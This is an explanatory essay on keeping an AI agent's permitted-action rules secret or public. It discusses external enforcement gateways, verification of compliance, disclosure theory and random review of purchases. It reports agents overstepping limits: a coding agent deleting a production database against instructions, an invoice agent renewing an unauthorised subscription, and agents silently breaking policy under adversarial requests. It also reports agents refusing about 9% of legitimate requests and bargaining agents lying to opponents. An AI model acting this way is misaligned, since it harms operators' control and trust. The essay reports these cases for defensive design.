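# Should an AI agent's permitted-action rules be secret? Confidentiality, outside verification and encrypted storage

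## What an agent's constraints contain and who might read them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching, sending messages, editing files and paying for things. The person or organisation that deploys an agent, its operator, usually writes down what the agent may do, what it may not do and when it must stop and ask a person. This is the agent's constraint document, and each entry in it, such as a spending cap or a list of allowed merchants, is a permitted-action rule. An operator can publish all of the document, part of it or none of it. Publishing the rules lets outsiders check them, but it also shows the agent's limits to fraudsters and trading partners.

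Take an invented case. A company runs a purchasing agent under four rules, and keeps them in a short file that software can read:

```
{
  "agent": "purchasing-agent",
  "version": 7,
  "allow": {
    "action": "purchase",
    "merchants": ["merchant-a", "merchant-b", "merchant-c"],
    "max_usd_per_purchase": 500
  },
  "ask_human": { "when": "amount_usd > 300" },
  "forbid": ["share_credentials"]
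}
```

An order for $250 of paper from merchant-a goes through without approval. One for $420 needs a person's approval, and one for $640 fails even if a person approves it. An order from any merchant other than the three allowed also fails, even with approval. The agent may never give out the company's passwords or card details.

Published formats look similar. Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open-source project, centres on a file called the Alignment Card. The sample card in its documentation has three lists. Bounded actions are those the agent may take on its own, namely search, compare and recommend. Forbidden actions are sharing credentials and subscribing to services. Escalation triggers are conditions under which the agent must hand the decision to a person, and the only one in the sample is a purchase value above 100.

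The company could move much of its file into a card. Its $300 approval threshold would replace the sample's 100, and the ban on sharing credentials would carry over word for word. The $500 cap and the merchant list fit less well, since the sample card has no field for a hard ceiling or approved sellers, and its lists of bounded and forbidden actions work by matching action names. A card also holds information the purchasing file lacks, including the agent's declared values and a commitment to keep decision logs for 90 days. Mnemom designed the card for strangers to read. Before two agents cooperate, a "value coherence handshake" compares their cards, which reveals each side's thresholds to the other.

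Caps and lists of this kind are beginning to appear in standards work. A September 2026 Internet-Draft at the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, describes agents whose actions may be limited by value caps, lists of allowed actions or domain restrictions. Their authority may also expire on a schedule, and the receiving system must be able to verify this without contacting the issuer.

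### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The company can put its $500 cap in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work, and rely on the model to comply. Or it can install an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against the rules and allows or blocks it. Many operators do both.

*Agent Safety is a Box*, by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues for checking an agent's actions outside the agent. His example is a rule that permits a refund only when the amount is under 500. A gateway enforces the rule, and the agent runs in an environment that can send network traffic only to that gateway. A clever message may well fool the model, but it doesn't affect the gateway's decision, because the gateway compares the refund amount with 500.

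To work this way, a rule must be written so that a program can test it. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, writes each rule as five items: an identifier, a type, the tools it covers, a testable condition, and the sentence of the written policy it implements. A "forbidden" rule denies the call when its condition holds, which suits the cap (amount above 500). A "precondition" rule denies the call unless its condition holds, which suits the approval threshold (amount at most 300, or a person has signed off).

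Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, measured how well a policy in the prompt alone prevents violations. They built a benchmark of tool calls under rules much like the company's, such as a $500 limit on transfers, and sent an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to produce a violation. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent executed a violating call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%, but the agent also refused around 9% of legitimate requests. The attacker model that wrote the requests had the policy text, so these results don't show how much hiding it would help.

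The failures are easy to miss. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that compiles written policies into gates, describes the usual pattern: the agent completes the visible task but silently breaks the rule, and the tool executes the call. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. The practice is still common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems depend on the model obeying its own instructions. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model and found that 67% of prompt-stage constraints were only requests to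 the model.

Weng and colleagues rank constraints by who can break them. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model errs or someone persuades it to break the rule. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound constraint does not fail because the agent has no means of breaking it. The company's cap, threshold and merchant list could naturally be checked in code. Its ban on sharing credentials is better made capability-bound, since a program has trouble recognising every way of giving away a password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using credentials outside the text the model works with, and an agent cannot disclose a card number it has never held.

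How many readers a rule needs also depends on where it is stored. The model reads a rule in the prompt as plain text, and anyone who gets the model to repeat the rule can read it too. If the rule is stored at the enforcement point, only the checking program needs to read it, but the agent then has no access to its own spending cap and proposes purchases that fail.

### Who might read the file

Seven kinds of reader matter for the purchasing agent, and the same text is worth different things to each.

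| Reader | What the reader could do with the text |
|---|---|
| Operator (the company) | Correct mistakes; show later what it had authorised |
| Agent | Plan purchases that will pass; repeat the rules to someone who asks cleverly |
| Storage host (whoever runs the database or cloud store) | Copy the file, alter it, or lose it to an intruder |
| Counterparty (a merchant or its agent) | Confirm that an order is within the agent's authority; price up to the cap |
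| Auditor | Compare the rules with the company's obligations and look for gaps |
| Public | Compare operators with one another; hold the company to its word |
| Attacker | Keep a fraud under $300, where no person looks; pose as an approved merchant |

One person may fit more than one row. A dishonest merchant is both a counterparty and an attacker, and a dishonest employee of the storage host also becomes an attacker once the file is worth stealing.

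The counterparty is a difficult case because it has both a legitimate use for the rules and an interest in abusing them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would know how far to push the price. In the paper's simulated auctions, sellers running on all ten models tested asked for more above their costs when they could see everyone's exact values than when they saw only a ranking. The bargaining results were more mixed. On a scale where an equal split scores one and no deal scores zero, exact information lowered the score for pairs of Grok 4.7 agents from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised it for pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents from 0.71 to 0.83.

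Those bargaining results come from disclosure on both sides. When only the seller knows the other side's limit, game theory predicts that the seller takes most of the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the reverse when five models haggled over ten cheap household goods. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit got less than half of the gain in every case, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the uninformed buyer took 70%. The informed side misled its opponent and then conceded anyway. This offers the company little reassurance, because agents that the researchers trained for profit struck better deals and lied more, and training both sides together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers. A merchant can also exploit a known cap without a skilled negotiator, by using a script that sets the price at $499.

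Some payment systems show each party only part of an agent's constraints. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, an open protocol for purchases by agents. A user who will be absent at the time of purchase signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain the conditions for the purchase. The Checkout Mandate, which covers what to buy, goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate, which covers the budget and the allowed means of payment, goes to the credential provider, the payment networks and the merchant's payment processor. The merchant therefore does not need to see the budget. However, AP2 also allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, and the separation then depends on the merchant's internal controls. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* also shares with each party only the minimum it needs.

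### A little cryptographic vocabulary

Hiding a rule from one reader while giving evidence about it to another requires some cryptography. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing a spending cap in the file from $500 to $600 produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. But because caps tend to be round numbers, an outsider could hash a few thousand likely files and look for a match. The operator can make such guesses useless by adding random data, called a salt, before hashing.

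A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key, so it ties a person or company to an exact text. An encryption key is a secret value that a program uses to scramble or unscramble text. Attestation is a statement, signed by isolated hardware, that identifies the program the hardware ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a payment was under a hidden cap, and reveals nothing else.

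### Four things an outside verifier may want to know

Suppose an insurer covers the company against fraudulent purchases. The insurer is an outside verifier, meaning anyone other than the operator who wants evidence about the rules or about whether the agent obeys them. "Can we trust this agent's rules?" contains four separate questions, and secrecy hinders each to a different degree.

Secrecy causes the least trouble when the insurer only wants to know that the rules exist and have not changed. On the day the contract starts, the company gives the insurer a salted hash of version 7. If a dispute arises a year later, the company discloses the file and the salt, and the insurer recomputes the hash. Until then, the insurer cannot tell from the hash what the file contains, or even whether it includes a useful rule.

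Even when the rules are public, it is hard to establish whether they are enforced, because the company may have published a $500 cap and switched the gateway off. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses this threat, in which a developer announces a safety filter and then skips or misconfigures it. The paper aims to provide evidence that a public filter ran while keeping the agent itself private. If the company hides its rules as well, the insurer can still use attestation to confirm that a known checking program ran on a file with the right hash. But the insurer loses a simple test. If the cap were published, it could have the agent attempt a $640 order and see whether the order failed, but with a hidden cap it doesn't know which result to expect.

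If the insurer can read the rules file, it can check in a minute whether the $420 purchase from merchant-b last Tuesday obeyed the rules. It sees that the amount is under the cap and the merchant is on the list, then asks to see the approval. If the file is hidden, the company's logs are a weak substitute. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, which outlines an evidence system called ProofWeave, observe that such records rarely prove that the intended control checked an action under the policy then in force. The insurer would want to know whether version 7 or a laxer version 6 applied on Tuesday. Cryptography can fill much of this gap. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an action carry a proof that it satisfies an agreed policy, which a verifier can check without trusting the agent. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between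 AI Agents* (2026) describes sending a proof about a private value instead of the value itself. Secrecy therefore makes compliance harder to prove, but not impossible. The proofs also gradually erode the secrecy, since an insurer that sees proof that $420 was within the cap learns that the cap is at least $420.

Secrecy does the most damage when the question is whether the rules themselves are good. A rules file with a $50,000 cap and no approval threshold can have an unchanged hash, a gateway that enforces it correctly and an agent that has always obeyed it. Mnemom's tools compare an agent's decision log with its Alignment Card and mark the log as verified if the two agree. Mnemom warns in its documentation that "Verified does NOT equal safe". Agreement with the card is no evidence that the card is good or that the outcome helped anyone. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies fixed logical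 rules to agents' tool calls, similarly cautions that determinism is not correctness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general point that the guarantees of runtime enforcement hold only if the policy supplied to it is correct.

The insurer could check a hidden number by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, for example that the cap is below $1,000. Missing rules are harder to detect. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. The purchasing agent's rules have the same gap. All four allow a $200 subscription from merchant-c, while the sample Alignment Card forbids subscribing to services. A person who reads the two files side by side sees the gap at once, but the insurer,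 with only hashes and proofs, would have to think of subscriptions unaided and ask about them.

Weng and colleagues had the same difficulty with program code, where a missing check leaves no trace. To find the missing checks, they had to list, without looking at the code, what each call to a model should enforce. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, 63% of the expected constraints were unmet. Judging a constraint document likewise requires a view of what the rules should be and access to the actual rules.

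Someone therefore has to read the file, though it need not be the insurer. *VeriRouter* (2026) describes a system for proving that the software that assigns queries to language models followed its hidden specifications. It does not address whether those specifications are an acceptable policy, but suggests that an independent auditor with private access review them, confirm that they match the published commitments (short values that fix their content without revealing it), and sign.

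## Deciding which rules to publish and which to hide

Because an auditor can read the company's whole file in private, the company can decide separately for each of the four rules who else may see it. People have long argued over such decisions, mostly about ciphers, firewalls and tax audits. Cryptographers tend to hold that a defence should work even when the enemy knows it. Some legal scholars have tried to list the conditions under which hiding a defence helps. Others, working with computer scientists, argue that an organisation can keep a rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone.

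### Defences that work when the enemy knows them

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its method, so that an army loses nothing if the enemy captures the manual. Only the key stays secret, and Kerckhoffs wanted correspondents to be able to remember it without notes and change it whenever they liked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, adopted the same assumption in 1949, and cryptographers usually quote it as "the enemy knows the system". He thought it was pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, since somebody will eventually find out how the system works.

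The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of RSA, a cipher whose method is public and whose only secret is each user's private key. Cryptographers trusted RSA because it had held up under vigorous attack since its invention. Swire adds that a small group may gain by hiding its method too, if it can guard it, though millions of internet users could never keep a shared method secret. The Allies, for example, made progress against Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, only after spies had learned enough about how it worked.

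For the purchasing agent, the "system" is the gateway and the kinds of rule it checks. The company can safely publish the fact that a program compares every order with a cap, a merchant list and an approval threshold. The $500 figure would make a very poor key. A good key is long and random, can't be found by trying, and is easy to replace. There are only twenty multiples of $50 up to $1,000 to try, every order gives the merchant a hint, and the company can't change the cap without changing what the agent may buy. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the company to hide the figure, but implies that it should be able to cope when a merchant learns it.

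### When hiding helps

In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a mailing list of security researchers, Swire described his work as an attempt to find out how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies beyond ciphers. Both sides agree that people should keep their passwords secret, but they disagree about whether to publish everything else that a defender knows and an attacker does not.

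*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "no security through obscurity", from computer security, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. Swire separates two effects of disclosure. It may help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases.

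| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The company's cap belongs in the military case because merchants gain from knowing it and few defenders do. Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to make them install a fix. The company has only one gateway and can tell the person who runs it. A vendor that ships the same rules file to thousands of customers has more to gain from disclosure. An outsider who read the file might notice that it has no rule about subscriptions, and every customer would benefit from hearing of the gap.

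Some evidence from software flaws suggests that both effects are real. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that were disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk from them. However, attacks on fully disclosed flaws also stopped sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. A summary published by the LSE attributes the earlier end to quicker countermeasures. This offers little reassurance to a company whose cap has leaked, because the company can't patch the problem as a software maker can. It can only lower the cap, and then the agent fails to buy things the company needs.

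In the rest of the model, Swire explains why secrecy protects a military base better than it protects a firewall. In the 2001 draft, he imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but a survivor will avoid the pit next time and may tell everyone else where it is. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on the number of attacks, how much an attacker learns from each one and how easily attackers share what they learn. The defender can restore some of that value by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random.

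A merchant can work out a hidden cap by varying the price it quotes each time the agent places an order. Suppose the agent buys whenever the price is within its cap. A merchant who thinks the cap lies somewhere between $1 and $1,000 can halve the range with each quote and find the cap to the dollar in ten quotes. Each quote above the cap loses the merchant only one sale. In practice the merchant would learn less from each quote, because the agent may refuse a price for other reasons, such as a better offer from merchant-b. The employee who approves orders above $300 might also notice that the price of paper keeps changing. The approval threshold is easier to find, because a $290 order goes through in seconds while a $310 order waits for the employee.

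The merchants also have some reason to keep quiet, since they compete with each other. Fraudsters often share what they find, but Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers follow a script and give up when a step fails. Secrecy may therefore delay attackers even when it can't last.

Surveillance is different, because an attacker can complete an attack without noticing a hidden camera. Similarly, the company might compare each quarter's invoices with market prices to find sellers whose prices gradually rise. A merchant learns nothing about this check when the company accepts an order, so the check can stay secret through hundreds of orders, as long as the company doesn't reveal it by how it acts on the results.

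Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, considers L, the amount an attacker learns from each attempt, harder to estimate than the model assumes, and warns that defenders who set it too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment on the post that L is often hard to estimate. It is safer for the company to assume that merchants learn quickly, which is a reason not to rely on keeping a number hidden.

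In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, is much more hostile to the model. He objects that it rests on a broad claim with no real support and never defines what makes secrecy "effective". He also thinks it confuses two meanings of "attack". Attackers usually study a program on their own machines, running it as often as they like, before they use what they find against a live system, so counting attacks on the live system misses most of their work. If an operator keeps a vendor's default rules, hiding them achieves almost nothing, because anyone can buy the same product and study the rules in private. A merchant cannot buy a copy of the operator's own settings, however, and has to probe the live agent, where the operator can watch. Aitel lists programs hosted by someone else, such as web applications, as one of the few exceptions to the pattern he describes.

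Operators may also hide rules for reasons that have little to do with security. The 2001 draft predicts that companies with monopoly power and government agencies will keep more secret than is good for society, because no competitor punishes them for it. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire (2006) assesses the effect of disclosure on security largely independently of its effect on competition. The distinction is useful for the cap because nearly all the harm from disclosing it is commercial.

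### Proving regular treatment without publishing the rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) covers automated public decisions such as visa lotteries, tax audits and airport searches. People subject to them want to know that the process is fair, and a few want to cheat it. If the US tax authority published the signs it associates with evasion, evaders would change their returns and the signs would stop working. Publishing a rule would not show that the process is fair either, because someone picked out for a search could still suspect that an officer ignored the rule. If the rule changes often, the published version may be out of date before anyone has finished analysing it.

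They propose that organisations prove "procedural regularity" instead, meaning that they apply an announced set of rules consistently in every case. In their use of the term, an organisation can announce and fix a rule without disclosing all of it. Applied to the company, regularity has four parts:

- The gateway uses the same rules for every order.
- The company fixes the rules before it knows which orders they will affect.
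- Anyone with the rules and the details of an order can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random choice in the process.

Suppose merchant-b suspects that the company holds up its orders for approval more often than merchant-a's. It wants to know whether the same threshold applies to both, but it doesn't need to know that the threshold is $300. The company can publish a commitment to its rules in advance and later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed rules produced each decision. Kroll and colleagues point out that courts already work with partial information, for example when they seal juvenile records or restrict classified evidence. But they consider it socially unacceptable for an organisation to disclose nothing about the basis for its decisions.

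The proposal has limits, some of which its proposers acknowledge. A regular procedure can consistently apply a bad policy. A commitment alone does not stop an organisation from committing to nonsense that it can never open, or from destroying the material needed to open the commitment. The methods also work far better when designed into a system from the start than when added later, which is a drawback for a company that has already deployed its agent.

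Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Bias often originates in wider social processes, so neither randomisation nor constraints fixed in advance can guarantee that a decision is free of it. If the company approved only merchants with ten years of trading history, it could prove that it applied this criterion identically to everyone, but newer firms would still have no chance. Somebody has to examine the criterion and who gets approved to see the problem. Proof of regularity is therefore good evidence about merchant-b's complaint of unequal treatment, but weak evidence about whether the company's policy is fair.

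### A test for each rule

The company can apply Kerckhoffs's principle by asking whether each rule in the file would still work if every adversary knew it. If it would, the company has no security reason to hide the rule, though it may have a commercial one. If it wouldn't, the company should try to repair the rule, because an adversary who can probe the agent will probably learn it anyway. The company can reasonably hide the rule in the meantime.

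Kroll and colleagues remark that, in credit scoring, people are more likely to game a measure they can change easily than one that is hard to change, such as annual income. This helps to predict which published rules people would game. A seller can change the price on an invoice in a second, but cannot easily change the bank account that the company verified when it approved the seller.

The ban on sharing credentials easily passes the test if the agent never holds any credentials. An attacker who reads the ban learns that there is nothing to steal, and may not bother to try. Swire makes the same point about a high castle wall, which attackers can see from far away before deciding whether to attack. A ban that exists only in the prompt fails the test, but keeping it secret would help little, because any attacker would guess that the company has such a rule. The company should take the credentials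 away from the agent and then publish the ban.

Whether the merchant list still works after publication depends on how the gateway recognises a merchant. If the gateway only compares names, a fraudster who knows the list can register an account called "merchant-b" and send invoices from it. If it checks a verified account or a digital signature, the list still works. Even then, criminals can learn from the published list which three firms are worth breaking into, and competitors can learn who supplies the company. Merchant-c may also learn that it is the only approved seller of some product and raise its price.

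Even if the company doesn't tell a merchant whether it is on the list, the merchant will find out when its orders succeed or fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, mentions merchants among the parties that may be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority. The company therefore loses nothing by telling merchant-a that it is on the list, but has no reason to tell it about the other two.

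The purchase cap still works in a narrow sense if it is published, because the gateway blocks a $640 order either way. But a seller who knows the cap can split that order into two of $320, since the cap limits the loss on each purchase and not the total. A daily limit for each merchant would close this gap, even if merchants knew about it. The remaining problem is commercial, because a seller who knows the cap can charge up to it.

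### What it costs to publish the cap

Suppose a merchant would normally charge $420 for a batch of printer cartridges, but raises its price to $500 after reading that the agent may spend up to that amount. The company overpays by $80, or by $16,000 over 200 such purchases.

That figure is the maximum loss, which occurs only if the merchant can raise its price every time without losing the sale. If the agent compares quotes from all three merchants and the merchant makes the sale at the higher price only a quarter of the time, the loss falls to $4,000. The person who approves orders above $300 may also remember that the same cartridges cost $420 last month.

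The company also cannot count the whole loss as the value of secrecy, because the merchant may discover the cap by probing. Hiding the cap saves $80 on each purchase only until that happens. If the merchant works it out after 20 purchases, secrecy has saved $1,600 and the company still loses the remaining $14,400. A secret is therefore worth the saving per transaction multiplied by the number of transactions before it gets out, which gives at least a rough answer to Aitel's complaint that the word "effective" is undefined.

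The agent could make the cap harder to find by occasionally refusing a price it could have accepted. Kroll and colleagues describe the same tactic in poker, where a good player sometimes bluffs so that opponents cannot read the quality of a hand from the bets. A merchant who sees the agent refuse $480 would no longer know whether the price was above the cap. But each time the agent bluffs, the company has to go without the cartridges or buy them elsewhere.

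A better fix is to stop using the cap to control prices. The company could add a rule that the agent pays no more than 5% above the lowest of three quotes. If the other merchants ask $420, the most any seller can get is $441, whether or not it knows the rule. The worst loss over 200 purchases falls from $16,000 to $4,200, and a merchant who learns of the rule has a reason to quote low. If the three merchants collude or only one of them stocks the product, the rule fails and the company again has to rely on keeping the cap secret.

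An insurer and a merchant each have a legitimate use for the cap, but neither needs the exact figure to be public. The company can tell the insurer in confidence, and some payment protocols let a merchant verify an order without seeing the budget. The sensible choice for most operators is therefore to publish that a cap exists and keep the number from sellers.

### A secret threshold or published odds

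The approval threshold fails the test outright because a cheat who knows the figure can keep every order below it. Hiding the $300 figure helps for a while, but the company should not expect it to stay secret, since the delay on a $310 order reveals it.

Random review avoids this weakness. Suppose the company announces that a person will check a fixed share of orders, chosen at random. A merchant who cheats, perhaps by billing for goods it never ships, gains G if nobody checks the order. If somebody does, the merchant loses the gain and also pays a penalty F, such as the profit on future business once the company drops it. With a review rate of r, cheating earns on average:

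(1 − r) × G − r × F

The merchant's expected profit from a fraud is negative whenever r is greater than G/(F + G). If the gain is $100 and the penalty is $900, the break-even rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. At a rate of 8%, the merchant makes an average of $20 per fraud, and at 12% it loses an average of $20.

Knowing all of these numbers doesn't help the merchant, because yesterday's draw gives it no clue about today's. A merchant that knows a fixed threshold can cheat below it forever without risk. But at a 10% review rate, a merchant that cheats on 20 orders in a row has only a 12% chance that nobody checks any of them.

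The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise fraud and that fraudsters face a real penalty, and an operator should check both assumptions before choosing a rate. If reviewers catch only half of the bad orders they look at, the break-even rate doubles to 20%. An approved merchant with years of business ahead has something to lose, but a stranger using a stolen account may lose nothing, and an operator would have to review every order to stop someone who has no penalty to fear. Random review therefore works best alongside a verified merchant list.

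The number of frauds matters too, because a merchant can lose its contract only once. Suppose a merchant sends ten $100 frauds in one afternoon and the company reviews 10% of orders. If the company recovers money only on the orders it checks, the merchant gains about $314 on average. If the company reviews all of the merchant's orders once it finds one fraud, the merchant loses about $238 on average. The company should therefore announce the follow-up search as well as the review rate.

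Deterring fraud takes a higher rate of checking when the merchant has more to gain. If a merchant could keep the full value of a $300 order and the penalty is still $900, checks deter fraud only if they cover more than 300/1,200, or 25%, of orders. The company could announce that a person checks every order above $300 and slightly more than a quarter of the rest, chosen at random. It could then publish the $300 threshold without encouraging fraud just below it.

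Researchers who study security games analyse the same problem on a larger scale. In their models, a defender with too few guards commits to a probability of protecting each target. The attacker observes these probabilities, perhaps by watching for weeks, and picks the best target, but still cannot know where the guards will be on a given day. Kroll and colleagues cite ARMOR, which used such a model to randomise patrols by police and federal air marshals at Los Angeles International Airport.

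A central lesson of this research is that the defender should check more often where the attacker could gain more. Suppose the company receives equal numbers of $300 and $100 orders, a cheat could pocket the full amount of either, and staff can review 17.5% of all orders. If they spread the reviews evenly, a fraud on a $300 order earns $90 on average, so cheats will concentrate on those. If they instead review 25% of the large orders and 10% of the small ones, neither kind of fraud earns anything on average, and the workload is the same. With a little more staff time, the company could make both kinds lose money on average.

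Random selection may also help the reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some approval steps can create an illusion of oversight because people ignore them or click through. Kroll and colleagues cite studies of human guards, which found that random variation in procedures reduced boredom and so improved vigilance. Those studies did not involve people approving purchases, and a reviewer who sees a quarter of the orders may still not read each one carefully.

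Published odds deter merchants only if merchants believe them. A company that announces it reviews 10% of orders could secretly review 2% to save on wages. A dishonest employee could also rerun the draw until a friend's order escaped review. Kroll and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation, since a computer can repeat a random choice thousands of times in a few minutes and keep the preferred result.

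The company can prevent rigging of the random draw that selects orders for review. At the start of each quarter, it gives its auditor a commitment to a secret random number. For each order, a program hashes that number together with the order's identifier and a public random value that appears only after the agent has placed the order. If the result falls in the lowest 10% of the possible range, the program sends the order for review. At the end of the quarter, the company reveals the secret number to the auditor, who repeats every draw and checks that every required review took place. Merchants know throughout that each order has a 10% chance of review, but nobody can predict the result before the agent places the order.

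### Defaults by type of rule

In the table below, hiding a rule means keeping it from the public and counterparties. An auditor should still read every rule, and a legal duty to disclose overrides any default.

| Type of rule | What disclosure costs | What disclosure buys | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on something the agent has no means of doing, such as sharing credentials | Almost nothing | Discourages attempts; lets outsiders notice missing bans | Publish |
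| Merchant list | Shows criminals whom to impersonate and competitors who the suppliers are | Merchants can confirm that they are approved | Tell each merchant its own status and hide the rest |
| Spending cap | Up to $80 a purchase in the example | Outsiders can test the gateway; sellers can confirm authority for an order | Publish that a cap exists and hide the figure |
| Price rule based on competing quotes | Little, unless the merchants collude | Gives sellers a reason to quote low | Publish |
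| Approval threshold with no checks below it | Fraud moves just below the figure | Assurance that a person sees large orders | Hide for now and add random review |
| Approval threshold with random review below it | Little, if the review rate is above break-even | The same assurance, without a safe zone for fraud | Publish |
| Rate of random review | Little, unless the rate is too low to deter | Deterrence | Publish, with evidence that the reviews happen |
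| Result of each random draw | Destroys the deterrent if cheats learn it before they act | Lets an auditor confirm the rate afterwards | Hide until the order is complete |
| Signs used to detect fraud | Cheats change their behaviour and the signs stop working | Allows debate over whether the signs are fair | Hide |

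## How published rules are exploited and how hidden rules leak

The company plans to publish its ban on sharing credentials and hide its $500 cap. The benefit of hiding the cap depends on how quickly outsiders would use a published figure and how quickly they will work out a hidden one. Most of the evidence about published rules comes from websites, because browsers and search engines can follow some rules only if the site publishes them.

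### Allowlists that anyone can read

Many websites send each visitor's browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the sources from which the browser may load scripts and other material. Its main purpose is to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's web page. A CSP works much like the company's merchant list, with the browser enforcing it. The policy can't be secret, because the browser has to read it and anyone can visit the site.

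Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, collected policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. Roughly 1.7 million hosts had a policy, but many used identical ones, leaving 26,011 distinct policies. Automated checks showed that an attacker could bypass 94.72% of these.

Of the 22,425 policies that tried to stop scripting attacks, 88% made an exception for scripts written directly into the page, which removes nearly all of the protection. The researchers could still bypass 51% of the 2,437 policies without obvious holes of this kind, mainly because of the domains those policies approved. Of the 15 domains that sites approved most often, 14 hosted something an outsider could use to run code. The researchers could bypass a larger share of policies with longer lists, including 94.8% of those that approved 12 hosts, the median number.

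The study counted policies that an attacker could bypass, not actual attacks. It also missed weaknesses specific to a single site, so the true share of weak policies was probably higher. Hiding the lists would have helped little, even if browsers had allowed it. Ten popular domains were enough to bypass 68% of the policies, so an attacker could have guessed a useful entry.

Approved parties can also change hands. If merchant-c closes and lets its web domain expire, whoever registers the domain next may inherit the approval. The company therefore has to keep checking its list of approved parties, even when the list has only three entries.

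Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep a long allowlist secure on a complex site. They recommended a nonce instead, a random value that the site generates each time it serves a page and attaches to its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry this value. The rule is public and only the short-lived value is secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

Sites have been slow to take this advice. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter in its yearly survey of the web, reports that 21.9% of sites had a CSP in 2025. Among those with script rules, 92% still had the exception for scripts written into the page, and about 20% used nonces. Browsers ignore the exception in some policies that also use nonces, so the exposed share is lower. Report URI (2026), which sells CSP monitoring, found the exception in 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026. Its figure is lower because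 it counted all policies, including those that don't restrict scripts.

Stricter policies seem to work when sites adopt them. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026), cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payouts for reported flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, after Google replaced weak public policies with stricter ones that were also public. Other improvements at Google may explain part of the fall, and Report URI has a product to sell.

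### How soon strangers read what is published

Certificate Transparency gives a good idea of how quickly strangers notice new public information. A website needs a certificate, a file that proves its identity to browsers. The organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs that nobody can edit, so site owners can spot certificates that others have obtained in their name. In 2016, Facebook used the logs to find unwanted certificates for some of its domains within an hour. The logs also reveal the names of new websites, including some that their owners would rather keep private.

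*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018), by Scheitle and colleagues, tested whether anyone was monitoring the public certificate logs. The researchers obtained certificates for 11 random, unguessable names and revealed the names only through the logs. The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after it appeared there. One machine then scanned 30 ports on the researchers' servers, probably for a malicious purpose.

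*Uninvited Guests*, by Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, reports similar results from a larger experiment. The researchers obtained 4,657 certificates over ten weeks from November 2021 and received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 internet addresses. The first request came after 5.9 minutes on average, and after 12 seconds at the fastest. They identified 105 malicious campaigns, but many of the other visitors seemed to be security firms looking for fake versions of well-known brands. The first readers of a published rules file might likewise include people who would report a gap in it.

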